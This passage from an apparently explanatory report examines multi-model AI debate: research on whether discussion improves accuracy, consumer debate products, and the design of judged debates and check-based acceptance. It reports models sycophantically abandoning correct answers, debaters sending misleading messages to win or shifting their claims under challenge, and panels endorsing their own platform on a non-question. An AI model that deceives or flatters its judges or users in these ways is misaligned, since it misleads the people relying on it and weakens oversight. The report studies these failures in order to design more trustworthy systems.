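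In this example, discussion makes the final vote slightly worse. The vote is right 78.4% of the time before any exchange and about 78.0% after one. By then all three models have read the same answers, so a misleading first round affects them all together.

The theorem requires each model's belief to match the average belief of the models it reads. This holds if the models start with the same beliefs and each reads all the others. The theorem also assumes that models only count answers and ignore the reasons behind them, so a careful proof adds one ball, the same as a lucky guess. Both examples from 2023 break this assumption, because a model found something useful in another's working. The theorem therefore explains why discussion fails when models only count answers, but it can't show that reasons never help.

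The measurements fit the theory only partly. Over five rounds, the average accuracy of the Qwen copies stayed within about five points on six of the seven sets of questions, but on formal logic it fell from 49% to 40%. These figures appear to start after the first exchange. On arithmetic, the copies averaged 54% at that point, while a single copy working alone scored 81%. If discussion left accuracy unchanged on average, it would not have produced such a drop.

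Choi and colleagues also tried to steer the discussions toward correct answers. In one version, models that already agreed with the majority kept their answers. In another, models adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both versions raised Qwen's average from about 73% to 76% in two-round discussions, but the simple vote was still slightly better.

### Giving up a right answer

Discussion can lower accuracy because most models in a capable group start with the right answer, so there are more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Suppose 80% of the first answers are correct. If models abandon 5% of their correct answers, accuracy falls by four percentage points. To make up for this, they have to correct 20% of their wrong answers, which is four times the rate at which they abandon correct ones.

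*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that discussion always made groups of models less accurate on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. Groups with more strong models than weak ones didn't always gain from discussion either. Choi and colleagues found a small gain when copies of Qwen discussed questions from the same set, so the harm depends on which models take part.

One likely cause is sycophancy, the tendency to agree, which also made a model judge change its decision more often when an objection came from a user. Du and colleagues noticed that their models were rather "agreeable" and suggested that training on human feedback might be responsible. In a discussion, each model receives the other models' answers where a user's request would normally appear, along with an instruction to take them into account. A model that has learned to please its user may then change its answer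 without finding any mistake in its own work.

Laddha and colleagues similarly explain their results by suggesting that when the only question is whether a solution is correct, a critique may do little more than pass one model's confident error to another that had been right. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that the pressure to agree removes useful disagreements too early. They also found that models debating as opponents may send misleading messages to win. Their alternative, which rewards models for sharing true and informative points, was better than earlier methods at finding errors when the two models were different.

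The wording of the instructions affects how readily models agree with each other. In the 2023 experiments, models encouraged to keep their own solutions took longer to agree and reached better answers. Smit and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. When they told models to agree with the others a certain percentage of the time, high percentages raised one method's accuracy on medical questions by about 15%.

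That method, called Multi-Persona, is closer to a judged debate. One model argues for an answer, and a second is told to contradict it, whether or not the answer is right. When told to agree more often, the second model mostly stopped attacking correct answers. Strong disagreement worked better on problems where the obvious answer is wrong. The right level of agreement for a task depends on how often the first answer is correct.

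Agreement after a discussion is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose three independent models, each right 70% of the time, choose between two answers. If all three agree before talking, they are right about 93% of the time, because three correct answers are far more likely than three wrong ones. If two copy the first instead, all three still agree but are right only 70% of the time. A user who sees only the final answers can't tell these cases apart, which is a problem for products that present agreement as reassurance (see "Debate features in consumer products"). Du and colleagues observed that models confidently affirmed a wrong answer once they had all settled on it.

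### When discussion helps

Most of the comparisons above used several copies of one model, which make mostly the same mistakes and so can correct few of each other's. When Zhang and colleagues picked a model at random from a varied set for each response, every discussion method they tested improved. In the 2023 experiments, Bard solved 11 of 20 school problems alone, ChatGPT solved 14, and the two together solved 17.

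Variety can make a group less accurate when some members are much weaker, so a useful partner needs different weaknesses but roughly similar ability. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 79% of the time. Asking the strongest model alone would be better. Such gaps in ability may partly explain why mixed groups did worst in Laddha and colleagues' experiment.

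Discussion has a clearer purpose when the participants have different evidence. Suppose three models each read a different third of a contract, and only one third contains the clause that settles a dispute. The model that has seen the clause could easily be outvoted if they voted immediately, but in a discussion it can quote the clause to the others. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) gives some indirect support. On tasks that combine text with other material such as images, a method in which models approached the problem from several perspectives improved substantially. The paper attributes this to the tasks offering more separate pieces of information to combine.

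Du and colleagues' procedure also did better on the same benchmark than in most of the earlier comparisons. It beat single answers, including step-by-step ones, on most question sets and with most models, while more adversarial methods often did worse than a single answer. However, those baselines used only one answer per question, so the result doesn't show that discussion beats a vote that uses the same amount of computation.

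The most favorable recent result comes from a task where one participant can notice something the others missed. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the faulty steps in long solutions to competition mathematics problems. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, read each solution separately and listed its errors, citing the exact step and quoting the evidence. In one version, a judge then checked and merged the lists. In the other, the copies discussed their findings under a moderator who chose the next speaker but couldn't see the problem or the solution.

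The researchers measured success with a balanced F1 score:

balanced F1 = 2RS / (R + S)

R is the share of faulty steps that a model flags, and S is the share of sound steps that it leaves alone. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 62.5% of the faulty steps and scored 73.7 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. The group of three open models beat them by up to 12 points, at 8 to 16% of the cost of Opus. This result does not show that a group always beats the best single model, since GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 alone.

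This group succeeded even though its members were copies of one model. A likely reason is that it pooled their findings instead of counting answers. If only one copy notices a false step, a vote would discard that finding. The moderated discussion kept a finding if a majority endorsed it or nobody contested it, and each copy could look up the cited step. The version with merged lists involves no discussion, so part of the benefit may come from reading the solution several times.

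A further test suggests that explaining errors helps a model more than only pointing them out. The researchers took 877 flawed attempts at problems from a 2026 mathematics competition and asked the model that had written them to try again. When they told it only which steps were faulty, 71.2% of the new attempts were correct. When they also gave it the explanation of each error and its severity, 76.2% were correct.

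An outside check can keep models from abandoning correct answers during a discussion. Choi and colleagues estimated how much this could help by using the known answers to lock in every correct response. In two-round discussions among copies of Qwen, average accuracy rose from 73% to about 82%, compared with 77% for voting. Nobody has those answers in real use, but for some tasks a program can run tests or verify a proof. Such a program could also pick out a correct solution from several independent attempts without any discussion. Discussion would then be worthwhile mainly when none of the first attempts passed.

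Researchers have studied these conditions less than the basic procedure. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that researchers had largely settled on one design, in which every model reads every other model's full answer and a vote decides the result. They had adopted it by convention, without systematically comparing it with the alternatives.

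## Debate features in consumer products

Most consumer products that let AI models argue or compare answers gather answers from several models, then summarize them or count votes. A few stage an argument for a listener, but judged debates are rare. The products differ mainly in whether the models read one another's answers and who decides what the user sees at the end.

### From the user's question to the output

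Google's debate feature is part of Gemini Notebook, a research tool with more than 30 million users that was called NotebookLM until July 2026 (Woodward, 2026, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*). A user uploads sources, such as lecture notes or a report, and requests an Audio Overview, in which two AI hosts discuss the sources. Audio Overviews have had a Debate format since September 2025 (Çelebi, 2025, *NotebookLM adds brief, critique, debate audio formats*).

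Google's help page *Generate Audio Overview in Gemini Notebook* describes a formal debate between two hosts. The recording ends without a verdict. Users can add instructions beforehand and, in interactive mode, interrupt with a spoken question, which the hosts answer from the sources before continuing.

Google intends the hosts to reflect the sources objectively rather than give their own opinions. The debate therefore depends on what the user uploads. If every document repeats the same mistake, nothing in the sources would lead either host to challenge it.

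The models in Perplexity's Model Council, which the AI search company launched in February 2026, never read each other's answers. According to the Indian business newspaper Mint, the user picks three models and asks one question. Each model answers separately, and another model, the synthesizer, compiles a table of where they agree, where they differ and which points only one of them raised. The user can also open the three full answers. The synthesizer resolves conflicts where it can, according to Hindustan Times' *Neural Dispatch* (2026), so it does part of a judge's job without a debate. At launch the feature required a subscription costing $200 a month.

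Microsoft also has a Model Council in Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes research reports. It runs a GPT model and a Claude model on the same question, keeps both full reports, and adds a summary comparing them. Researcher's default mode, Critique, is closer to debate. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, GPT writes a draft and Claude reviews it to improve its structure, completeness and citations. Claude acts much like a critic, except that no judge decides whether its objections are right.

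Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published LLM Council in November 2025. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) quotes him describing it as a simple web app that people run on their own computers. According to the technology site VentureBeat, four models first answer the user's question, then each model reviews and ranks the anonymized answers. Finally, a "chairman" model reads the question, answers and rankings, and writes one reply. The models don't defend their answers against bad reviews, so this is peer review rather than debate. The default chairman and one of the four council members are both Gemini models, so the chairman may be weighing its own answer against the others.

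Felix Wunderlich and a colleague built the AI Roundtable at Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service. Wunderlich's *About the AI Roundtable* describes two modes. In a poll, each model picks one of the user's answer options and gives a reason, without being told that other models are taking part. A debate starts the same way, but if the models disagree, each one then receives the others' names, votes and reasons and can change its vote. Another model reads the transcript and writes a summary. In this report's terms, this debate mode is a multi-model discussion with open positions.

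A few small tools do assign sides. One randomly assigns two models opposite sides of a controversial proposition. The user votes, reads both arguments, votes again, and only then learns which model argued which side. This is the closest of these designs to a judged debate, with the user as judge. But most of the propositions are about what should be legal or what people ought to do, so they have no correct answer to compare the verdict with.

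| Feature | Who picks the positions? | What evidence can the models use? | Who checks claims? | What ends the exchange? | What does the user receive? | Has the maker tested accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Notebook, Debate format | Google's system, which the user can steer | The user's documents | Nobody, unless the listener does | The end of the recording | Audio | No known test |
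| Perplexity Model Council | Each model | Probably the web, as elsewhere in Perplexity | A synthesizer compares answers | The synthesis | Comparison table and three answers | No known test |
| LLM Council | Each model | The user's text and what the models know | The models rank the answers | The chairman's reply | One reply, with the answers behind it | No known test |
| AI Roundtable, debate mode | Each model | Depends on the model, as some search the web | Other models may object | A unanimous first vote, or a later vote | Votes, reasons and a summary | No |
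| Microsoft Critique | No opposing sides | The web and the user's work files | Claude reviews GPT's draft | The end of the review | One report | Yes, on 100 tasks |
| Microsoft Model Council | Each model | The web and the user's work files | Nobody, though a summary marks differences | The summary | Two reports and a summary | No known test |
| Small tools with assigned sides | The tool, often at random | Varies | The opponent, if it can reply | A set number of speeches | Two arguments and a vote | No known test |

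### A vote on a question nobody asked

One public session of the AI Roundtable shows how little checking can take place. Someone pasted the text of the site's own start page into the question box, including the button labels and the words "Ask anything". The text contained no question, but the answer options defaulted to yes and no, and six models debated it.

GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast objected that there was nothing to vote on, and chose "no". The other four interpreted the text as a question about whether the AI Roundtable is a good idea, and chose "yes". Claude Opus 4.6 admitted that the objection was technically correct but argued that the quality of the debate had proved the concept. Opper then gave the user a summary that described the debate as "empirical proof of the platform's worth".

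In this session, Sonar Pro, a Perplexity model that cites web pages, wrote that debate between models raises accuracy to 76%, from 54% without it. These numbers match Khan and colleagues' results for a model judge that couldn't read the story, where 54% was the accuracy after consultancy. They aren't evidence that a panel's vote is likely to be right.

Two other models repeated the 76% figure, and Claude wrote that Sonar Pro's citations had strengthened its confidence. The two dissenters called the research irrelevant but didn't question the numbers. The summary then called the figure "76% truth convergence", which Khan and colleagues never measured. Someone who read only the result would see a four-to-two endorsement and miss the correct objection, which two models had made clearly in the full transcript.

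Voting makes a guess look like a measurement. In another session, the models voted on how accurate such discussions are. Opper's transcript shows that GPT-5.4 voted for 61 to 80% even though one of the models had pointed out that the search results contained no accuracy figures.

### What the published scores measure

Opper publishes more figures than most makers. Its *AI Roundtable stats* (2026) covers 32,219 public sessions up to 19 November 2026. All the models agreed in 36% of the completed sessions, more than two-thirds agreed in another 19%, and a smaller majority agreed in 10%. The remaining 35% ended without a majority.

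The page also ranks models by "win rate", the share of sessions in which the panel settled on the option the model had voted for. GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 89.4%. Opper states that this measures agreement with the group, not correctness, since the questions have no correct answer on record. A model that alone spotted an error would lower its win rate by voting against the group.

A high win rate is also easier to get than it looks, because a model's own vote counts toward the majority. Suppose three models each choose between two options by coin toss. Each model is in the majority unless the other two both disagree with it, which happens a quarter of the time, so each has a win rate of 75%.

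"Influence" counts how often a model that changed its vote named another model as the reason. Claude Opus 4.7 ranks first with 2,984 changed votes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks third with 2,103. But Gemini took part in far more sessions. Per 100 sessions, Claude is credited with about 29 changed votes and Gemini with about 8. The sessions include polls, where votes can't change, so the rates in debates must be higher. Both the totals and the rates measure only how persuasive the models are to each other.

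Karpathy noticed the same gap between approval and quality when he used his own council to read chapters of a book. The models kept praising GPT-5.1 as the most insightful and ranking Claude lowest, but Karpathy found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini, VentureBeat reports. His preference is one reader's taste, but it fits the finding that some model judges favor longer answers.

Microsoft has published the only known accuracy test by a maker of these features, and it covers Critique, not Model Council. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on the Copilot blog, reports scores on DRACO, a set of 100 complex research tasks from ten fields. Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity's research tool, a lead of nearly 14%. The standard error was 1.9 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

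The comparison doesn't show how much the second model contributed, though. Microsoft took all the other scores in its chart from the paper that introduced the benchmark. Researcher may have done better because of its search system, its instructions or its first draft, and a comparison with rival products can't separate those effects from the effect of the review. Testing the review itself would require running the same system without Claude's step.

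A commenter on *Show HN* (felix089, 2026), the post that introduced the AI Roundtable on the forum Hacker News, asked whether a debate leads to better decisions than asking one model well and checking its work. The commenter, who had built internal tools for a team of 35 people, complained that models that see each other's answers reword them without changing their reasoning. That is one person's impression, but no maker has published an answer to it.

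### What makes an exchange enjoyable

A debate format supplies the conflict that a good show needs, even when the subject contains none. TechRadar's *Google NotebookLM's AI podcast hosts can now get into an argument* welcomed the new audio formats as more animated and opinionated. If a user uploads a washing machine manual and asks for a debate, the hosts will have to find two sides to it, and they may end up arguing over whether to clean the filter monthly even though the manual says to do so.

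People also like to follow characters. Two voices with different temperaments are easier to listen to than one, and on the AI Roundtable the characters are well-known brands. This encourages people to take whatever a model argues as its opinion. When positions are assigned, that is a mistake, because the same model would have argued the opposite if it drew the other side.

Open positions are only somewhat safer to read this way, because a model's answer can vary from one attempt to the next. The AI Roundtable grew out of this problem. In early 2026, people were asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash their car. The right answer is to drive, since the car needs to be there. Most of the answers people posted were wrong, but results from the same test varied, so Wunderlich asked 53 models the question ten times each. A Roundtable session asks each model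 once per round. If a model would choose "yes" in 60% of attempts, two separate sessions would show it taking opposite sides 48% of the time.

In September 2026, the broadcaster Zev Shalev put Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on a live panel and asked whether they protect their makers. Claude replied "Yes, sometimes". ChatGPT conceded that one of its answers had in effect been a dodge, but said it couldn't establish a motive. The episode was titled *THREE AIs ADMIT ON AIR THEY PROTECT THEIR MAKERS* (Shalev, 2026). These replies are poor evidence that the models favor their makers, though they may well do so. A model that tends to agree with whoever is questioning it could make the same confession without any such bias. A better test would compare what a model writes about its maker with what it writes about a competitor.

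### Equal time and settled questions

Part of a debate's appeal is its fairness, which usually means giving each side equal time. When the evidence is lopsided, equal time misleads the audience about how open the question is, a problem journalists call false balance. If a user uploaded a history of the Apollo program and a book claiming that NASA faked the Moon landings, a debate between the two would give each one host and half of the recording.

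With assigned positions, the mere fact that someone is arguing for a claim is no evidence for it. The rules guarantee a speaker for each side, so a speaker for the faked landings would appear whether NASA faked them or not. In terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(speaker | claim true) / P(speaker | claim false)

A model assigned a position will argue for it with probability 1 whether the position is true or false, so hearing it argue that side doesn't change the odds that the position is true. Only what the model manages to show should change anyone's mind. When models choose their own positions, a disagreement carries some information, because they could have agreed.

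Listeners may not reason like this, and some will drop a correct belief after hearing a good case against it. In a 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, about one in ten readers who started out right switched to the wrong answer, and about one in three who started out wrong switched to the right one. If the same rates applied to a settled question that 90 people out of 100 already get right, roughly nine would switch to the wrong answer and about three to the right one, leaving about 84 who were right.

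At those rates, a debate does harm when more than about 77% of the audience is right beforehand. This threshold is very rough, because the groups were small and the topics obscure, and people may hold on to familiar facts more firmly. It fits the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, in which debate helped judges who had been right only about 63% of the time. So equal time helps when many people are mistaken, and does the most damage when almost everyone is already right.

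Interest in a subject isn't a good sign that it is unsettled. On the AI Roundtable, the most popular subject by far was AI itself, with 1,831 sessions, and the models reached agreement in only 45% of them, compared with 59% of sessions on space. Some of this difference must come from how users phrase their questions, since asking whether something is good leaves more room for disagreement than asking whether it happened.

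### Letting the audience decide

Audiences like to have a winner, and a vote is an easy way to pick one. A vote can measure either total support or the change in support, depending on how the organizer counts it. Suppose 70 people out of 100 favor a proposal before a debate and 60 favor it afterwards. Either side can truthfully claim victory, because the supporters still have a clear majority, but the opponents have gained ten votes, and in many public debates the side that gains the most votes wins.

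The small tool that assigns sides at random takes votes before and after each debate and compares models by how often they change minds. Random assignment is sensible because, over many debates, each model will defend about as many strong cases as weak ones. Hiding the models' names until the second vote also keeps people from backing their favorite brand. The result is a fair measure of persuasiveness, but the experiments on rhetoric showed that persuasiveness can come from good evidence or from an impressive style, and the votes don't distinguish between them.

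People who vote on a website are self-selected. A thousand votes from people who enjoy AI debates may give a precise estimate of what such people think but a poor estimate of what others think. Even with a representative audience, votes only show the product's maker what the audience found convincing. When a question has no recorded answer, collecting more votes doesn't help establish whether the winning side was right.

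### When the models agree at once

Products can also fail by having too little conflict. When Coyne passed messages between two chatbots by hand, they agreed about everything until he gave them opposing roles. The AI Roundtable has the same problem when models give the expected, agreeable answer. In a session on Opper's site, six models voted unanimously that the AI Roundtable "is ethical and should exist". One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, argued that the platform combats the "black box" problem because users can see the deliberation. No model was assigned to be a skeptic, who could have replied that a model's written reasons don't necessarily show how it arrived at its vote.

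The rules make this worse by ending the session if the first vote is unanimous, so the models never see each other's reasons. This saves money and keeps the votes independent, but the answers with the most support get the least scrutiny. On the car-wash question, if every model on the panel had missed the point, they would all have voted that the user should walk, and the session would have ended.

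Wunderlich writes that agreement among five leading models is a stronger signal than any single answer. This is true to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and more so when they answer separately than when they agree after a discussion. Opper's totals combine the two, so the 36% of sessions counted as unanimous include some in which every model reached the answer separately and others in which a dissenter gave way. ScienceBlog's *Five AI models collaborate to ace US medical licensing exams* reports that a council of models never reached the correct answer when all its members had started with wrong ones, a limit that applies to both kinds of agreement.

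A model that prefers another model's answer to its own may be impartial rather than agreeable. Karpathy was surprised at how often models in his council did this. But if four answers are equally good and one is the model's own, an impartial model would put another model's answer first three times out of four on average.

Makers present agreement as a reason to trust an answer, and Microsoft suggests users can choose between its two reports "with higher confidence". Higher confidence is only useful if accuracy rises with it, and accuracy didn't measurably rise with confidence when Carro and colleagues had people talk with two opposing models. Nobody has run a similar test on the users of these products, who mostly see a summary instead of talking to the models.

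The Hindustan Times columnist doubted that using more models makes a correct answer more likely, but expected it to leave fewer gaps. Fewer gaps is the more plausible benefit. Three reports on a planned purchase may all use the same wrong price, but one may include a running cost that the others left out. The Hacker News commenter likewise thought the best use was finding questions on which models disagree wildly, since a person should look into those.

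### What entertainment is good for

The entertaining version still has some value. Tom's Guide's *Cet outil bluffant compile ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude et Grok* quotes Karpathy as saying that it is interesting to see several models' answers side by side, and even more fun to read what they think of each other's. He had built the tool to use while reading a book. The car-wash question was a joke that spread online, and Wunderlich's test of it drew more than 400 comments on Hacker News, few of them from people who would have opened a paper on how models reason.

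A debate can also introduce people to an argument they hadn't met. Someone who has only heard the case for a policy learns roughly what the case against it is, even from a mediocre exchange. Assigning positions helps here because it brings out the less popular side, which a panel of agreeable models would leave out. The user doesn't need a verdict to benefit, and may be better off without one.

Some designs let the user take part in the debate. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) presents a research interface in which a person deliberates with several models. A moderator model assigns their roles and manages turns, and the system keeps a running summary of what the participants agree on and which questions are still open. The user can look up the open questions, though a list of them is less satisfying than a winner.

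Gemini Notebook can serve the same purpose, because the documents are alongside the debate. While the audio plays, a listener can search the sources and ask for citations. If a host makes a surprising claim about the Moon landings, the listener can go to the passage it came from and see whether it is in the history or the other book.

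## Designing and testing a debate that users can rely on

Most debate features leave it to the listener to trace a surprising claim back to its source. A more reliable product would check claims itself before answering. The following invented example does this with a short judged debate, consisting of one answer, one critique and a verdict.

### One question about a lease

A tenant uploads a 30-page lease and asks for the last day she can give notice if she wants to leave on 31 August.

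If a model answers "1 August" because clause 14 requires 30 days' notice, the product makes it state the date, the clause and the calculation separately, and saves all three. The model then can't change what it meant when challenged, which is what the debater in OpenAI's experiments did with the words "the iceberg".

A second model, the critic, works out its own date from the lease before it sees the first answer. This keeps it from simply agreeing. Choosing a critic from a different developer makes the two models less likely to share a mistake.

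The critic then has 100 words to name a fault that someone can check, for example by pointing to a clause or a step in the calculation. "The answer may overlook important exceptions" doesn't count, because nobody could show it's false. The critic may also report that it found no fault, since a critic that must always object will attack correct answers too. Here it objects that clause 22 requires 60 days' notice from tenants of furnished flats.

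Software then confirms that the quoted words appear in clause 22, which catches invented quotations. The judge, a third model, reads the whole clause and the lease's definition of "furnished", because a genuine quotation can come from the wrong context, as one did in the Teena debate. A short program counts back 60 days from 31 August and gets 2 July, so the date doesn't depend on a model's arithmetic. If the critic had found no fault, the product would still check clause 14 and the original calculation, in case both models had missed the same error.

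The judge rejects 1 August. The date of 2 July is a new claim, so it goes through the same procedure, this time with the first model as critic. If it passes, the tenant receives it with a confidence level, such as 90%. That number should come from earlier test questions on which about 90 of every 100 such verdicts were right. It should not come from a feeling of certainty, because consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate in the experiment by Carro and colleagues.

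Now suppose the lease never states whether the flat is furnished. More argument won't settle that, and a judge forced to choose would be guessing. The product should return no verdict and tell the tenant both dates and which fact is missing. She can then ask her landlord, or give notice by 2 July to be safe.

### What users do with explanations

Even a good verdict helps only if users can tell when to doubt it. User studies suggest that the tenant should see clause 22 itself, not just a model's argument for the verdict.

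In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check answers about three news articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and another read a model's explanation of it.

| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
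|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 98% | 60% |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Neither overall accuracy nor people's confidence differed significantly between the groups. But people who read the explanations accepted nearly every answer, so they caught far fewer errors. Explanations did the most harm on answers that combined several parts of the article, such as a list of threats to an animal.

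These explanations resembled consultancy more than criticism, because Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each answer. They told participants, however, that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The experiment is therefore evidence that explanations supporting an answer can mislead people, but it doesn't test whether an independent critic's objections would also do so.

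People read evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims with an AI system's verdict on each. Two source documents were one click away in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies, where people had to follow links to other sites, only 10 to 28% did.

Participants used the verdict about 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, whether or not it came with a written explanation. But the explanation made them less thorough, as 55 to 57% of those who got one opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who didn't. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. A product should therefore name its sources as well as quote them.

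A debate can also fail by having no effect on its readers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compares several kinds of AI help for people who rate the accuracy of statements. On statements the model had got wrong, raters who saw its judgement, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters, while those who saw only its evidence did about as well as unaided raters. Debate didn't help raters when the model was right or hurt them when it was wrong, possibly because they ignored it.

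Some designers try to make users think before they accept an answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed an AI writing assistant's plans and drafts, with different prompts to help them. Those given the "Assumptions" prompt missed the fewest errors, and those given "WhatIf" missed the most. Both prompts presumably seemed sensible to their designers, which is a good reason to test such details on users.

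### A four-way test

Before releasing a debate feature, its developer should test whether a cheaper method works as well. The test needs a few hundred questions with known answers, drawn from the intended use, such as real questions about leases that a housing lawyer has answered. The wrong answers should be ones the model produced on its own, because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Irons and colleagues had to plant errors because all 15 of their model's original answers were accurate.

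The maker then compares four methods, with different people judging each one so that nobody sees the same question twice:

- a single answer, which the user can compare with the source
- the same answer with one independent critique
- a full debate of several rounds about the answer
- a vote among seven separate answers, which costs as much as the debate.

In the first three, the user accepts or rejects the model's answer. In the vote, the product accepts the answer if most of the others match it. "No verdict" counts as a rejection, because the user still has to ask someone else.

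Suppose the model answers 200 questions and gets 160 of them right. These results are invented:

| Method | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted, of 40 | Right answers rejected, of 160 | Running cost | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 82% | 32 | 4 | 1 cent | 20 seconds |
| One critique | 89% | 12 | 10 | 3 cents | 50 seconds |
| Full debate | 88% | 11 | 13 | 7 cents | 150 seconds |
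| Vote of equal cost | 85% | 24 | 6 | 7 cents | 20 seconds |

To choose between them, the maker has to put a dollar cost on each kind of error. Suppose a tenant who acts on a wrong answer loses $100 on average, one who rejects an answer, right or wrong, pays an adviser $10, and reading time is worth $18 an hour. The maker should then use one critique, which costs an average of $8.18 per question, compared with $8.42 for a full debate, $13.27 for a vote and $16.71 for a single answer.

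The debate let through one fewer wrong answer, but a difference of one in 40 could easily be luck. If different people judged each method, the maker would need to test roughly 5,000 wrong answers per method to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small. The drop from 32 to 12 is much too large to be luck.

The decision changes with the stakes. If a wrong answer costs $1 and a rejection costs 20 cents, as it might for a quiz question, the single answer is cheapest at 28 cents, compared with 38 cents for one critique. Avoiding such a small error isn't worth spending 150 seconds reading a debate.

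Measuring only accuracy would have hidden much of this. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats overreliance (accepting bad advice) and underreliance (rejecting good advice) as separate failures that each need their own measurement. It also notes that a user who agrees with a model may have reached the same answer without it, so the maker should record users' own answers first, as Carro and colleagues did.

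The table should also include the accuracy of a user who accepts every answer, which requires no extra testing. That user would be right 80% of the time, and a method that can't beat this isn't helping. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) show that people can do worse than if they had accepted every answer. They gave 192 people hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question an AI model that was right on three of their four questions, and half of the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers.

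People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who hadn't. Someone who always believed the model would have been right 75% of the time. Reading both arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, but it helped on the questions the model had got wrong. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people research a model's answers online, and the people became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Telling users to check answers themselves is therefore not enough.

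If one critique doesn't help, the critic may know no more than the judge, or the judge may not be checking the critic's claims, as in the two failed pairings in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The maker should repeat the test whenever it replaces one of the models, since the results could change.

### Accepting an answer only on passed checks

The four-way test measures average error over many questions, but the tenant needs a reliable answer about one lease. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) describes a procedure that limits the risk of accepting any particular false claim. One model defends a claim and a person questions it. However eloquently the model argues, the person may accept the claim only after enough checks have passed.

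The main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, draws one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel that starts at 10:15, the check fails and the organizer rejects the schedule.

Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the person does it correctly, and c the lowest probability that the person does it correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes. A false claim then passes with probability at most

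q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The person keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by q̄, so a more demanding check raises it more. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they are willing to take of accepting a false claim. If a check fails or the rounds run out first, they reject it.

For a false claim, the score can't rise on average, because it grows by a factor of 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise drops to zero. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and can't rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. With δ at 5%, the person therefore accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time, however the model adapts its answers.

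In an invented example, q is 0.4 and c is 0.9, so q̄ is 0.46. Three passed checks leave a risk of up to 9.7%, and four reduce it to 4.5%. But a true claim has to survive all four checks as well. If a is the lowest probability that an honest model supplies the evidence a check needs, the chance of accepting a true claim after n checks is at least

(a × c)ⁿ

With a at 0.95, this is 53% for four checks, so the person might reject a true claim almost half the time. If a rises to 0.99 and c to 0.98, the guarantee rises to 89% and the risk of accepting a false claim falls to 2.9%. Making each check easier to do correctly can help more than adding checks.

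Zhang, Foster and Sedoc compare several small checks with one large one, using the product of two large tables of numbers. A person can check the product by redoing the whole multiplication or by running a quick random test that a wrong product passes at most half the time. Under the paper's assumptions, five quick tests limit the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for redoing the multiplication, because a person is more likely to slip in the long calculation. The result depends on the assumed difficulty of that calculation, and when the researchers halve it, redoing the multiplication also meets their 5% target.

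Random checks work poorly when only one of many entries is wrong. If a schedule violates one of its 100 requirements, a random draw selects that requirement 1% of the time. With c at 0.9, the organizer would need 332 passed checks to reach the 5% target. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker.

The tenant's problem is more basic, because nobody has a complete list of the ways her answer could be wrong. Nobody knows how likely reading clause 14 is to expose an exception in clause 22, so she can't calculate q. An independent critic may well find the exception, but it isn't guaranteed to.

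Even when someone can work out q, users may break the rules on which the guarantee depends:

- They check whatever looks interesting, or whatever the model suggests, instead of drawing at random. The method allows such questions if a fixed share of the checks stays random, but the evidence then builds up more slowly. With one random check in five, the 100-item schedule would need 1,663 passed checks.
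- They count a clear explanation as a passed check, although it exposes no errors.
- They excuse a failed check because the model apologizes and offers a correction. A corrected answer is a new claim with its own risk. If a user reviews ten false versions in turn at a 5% risk each, the chance of accepting one of them can reach 40%.
- They get tired, or the model presents accurate records in a confusing way. The value of c has to hold in every round and against every such tactic, so a good average from a user study isn't enough.
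- They trust records that are out of date. The schedule may match them perfectly and still be wrong.

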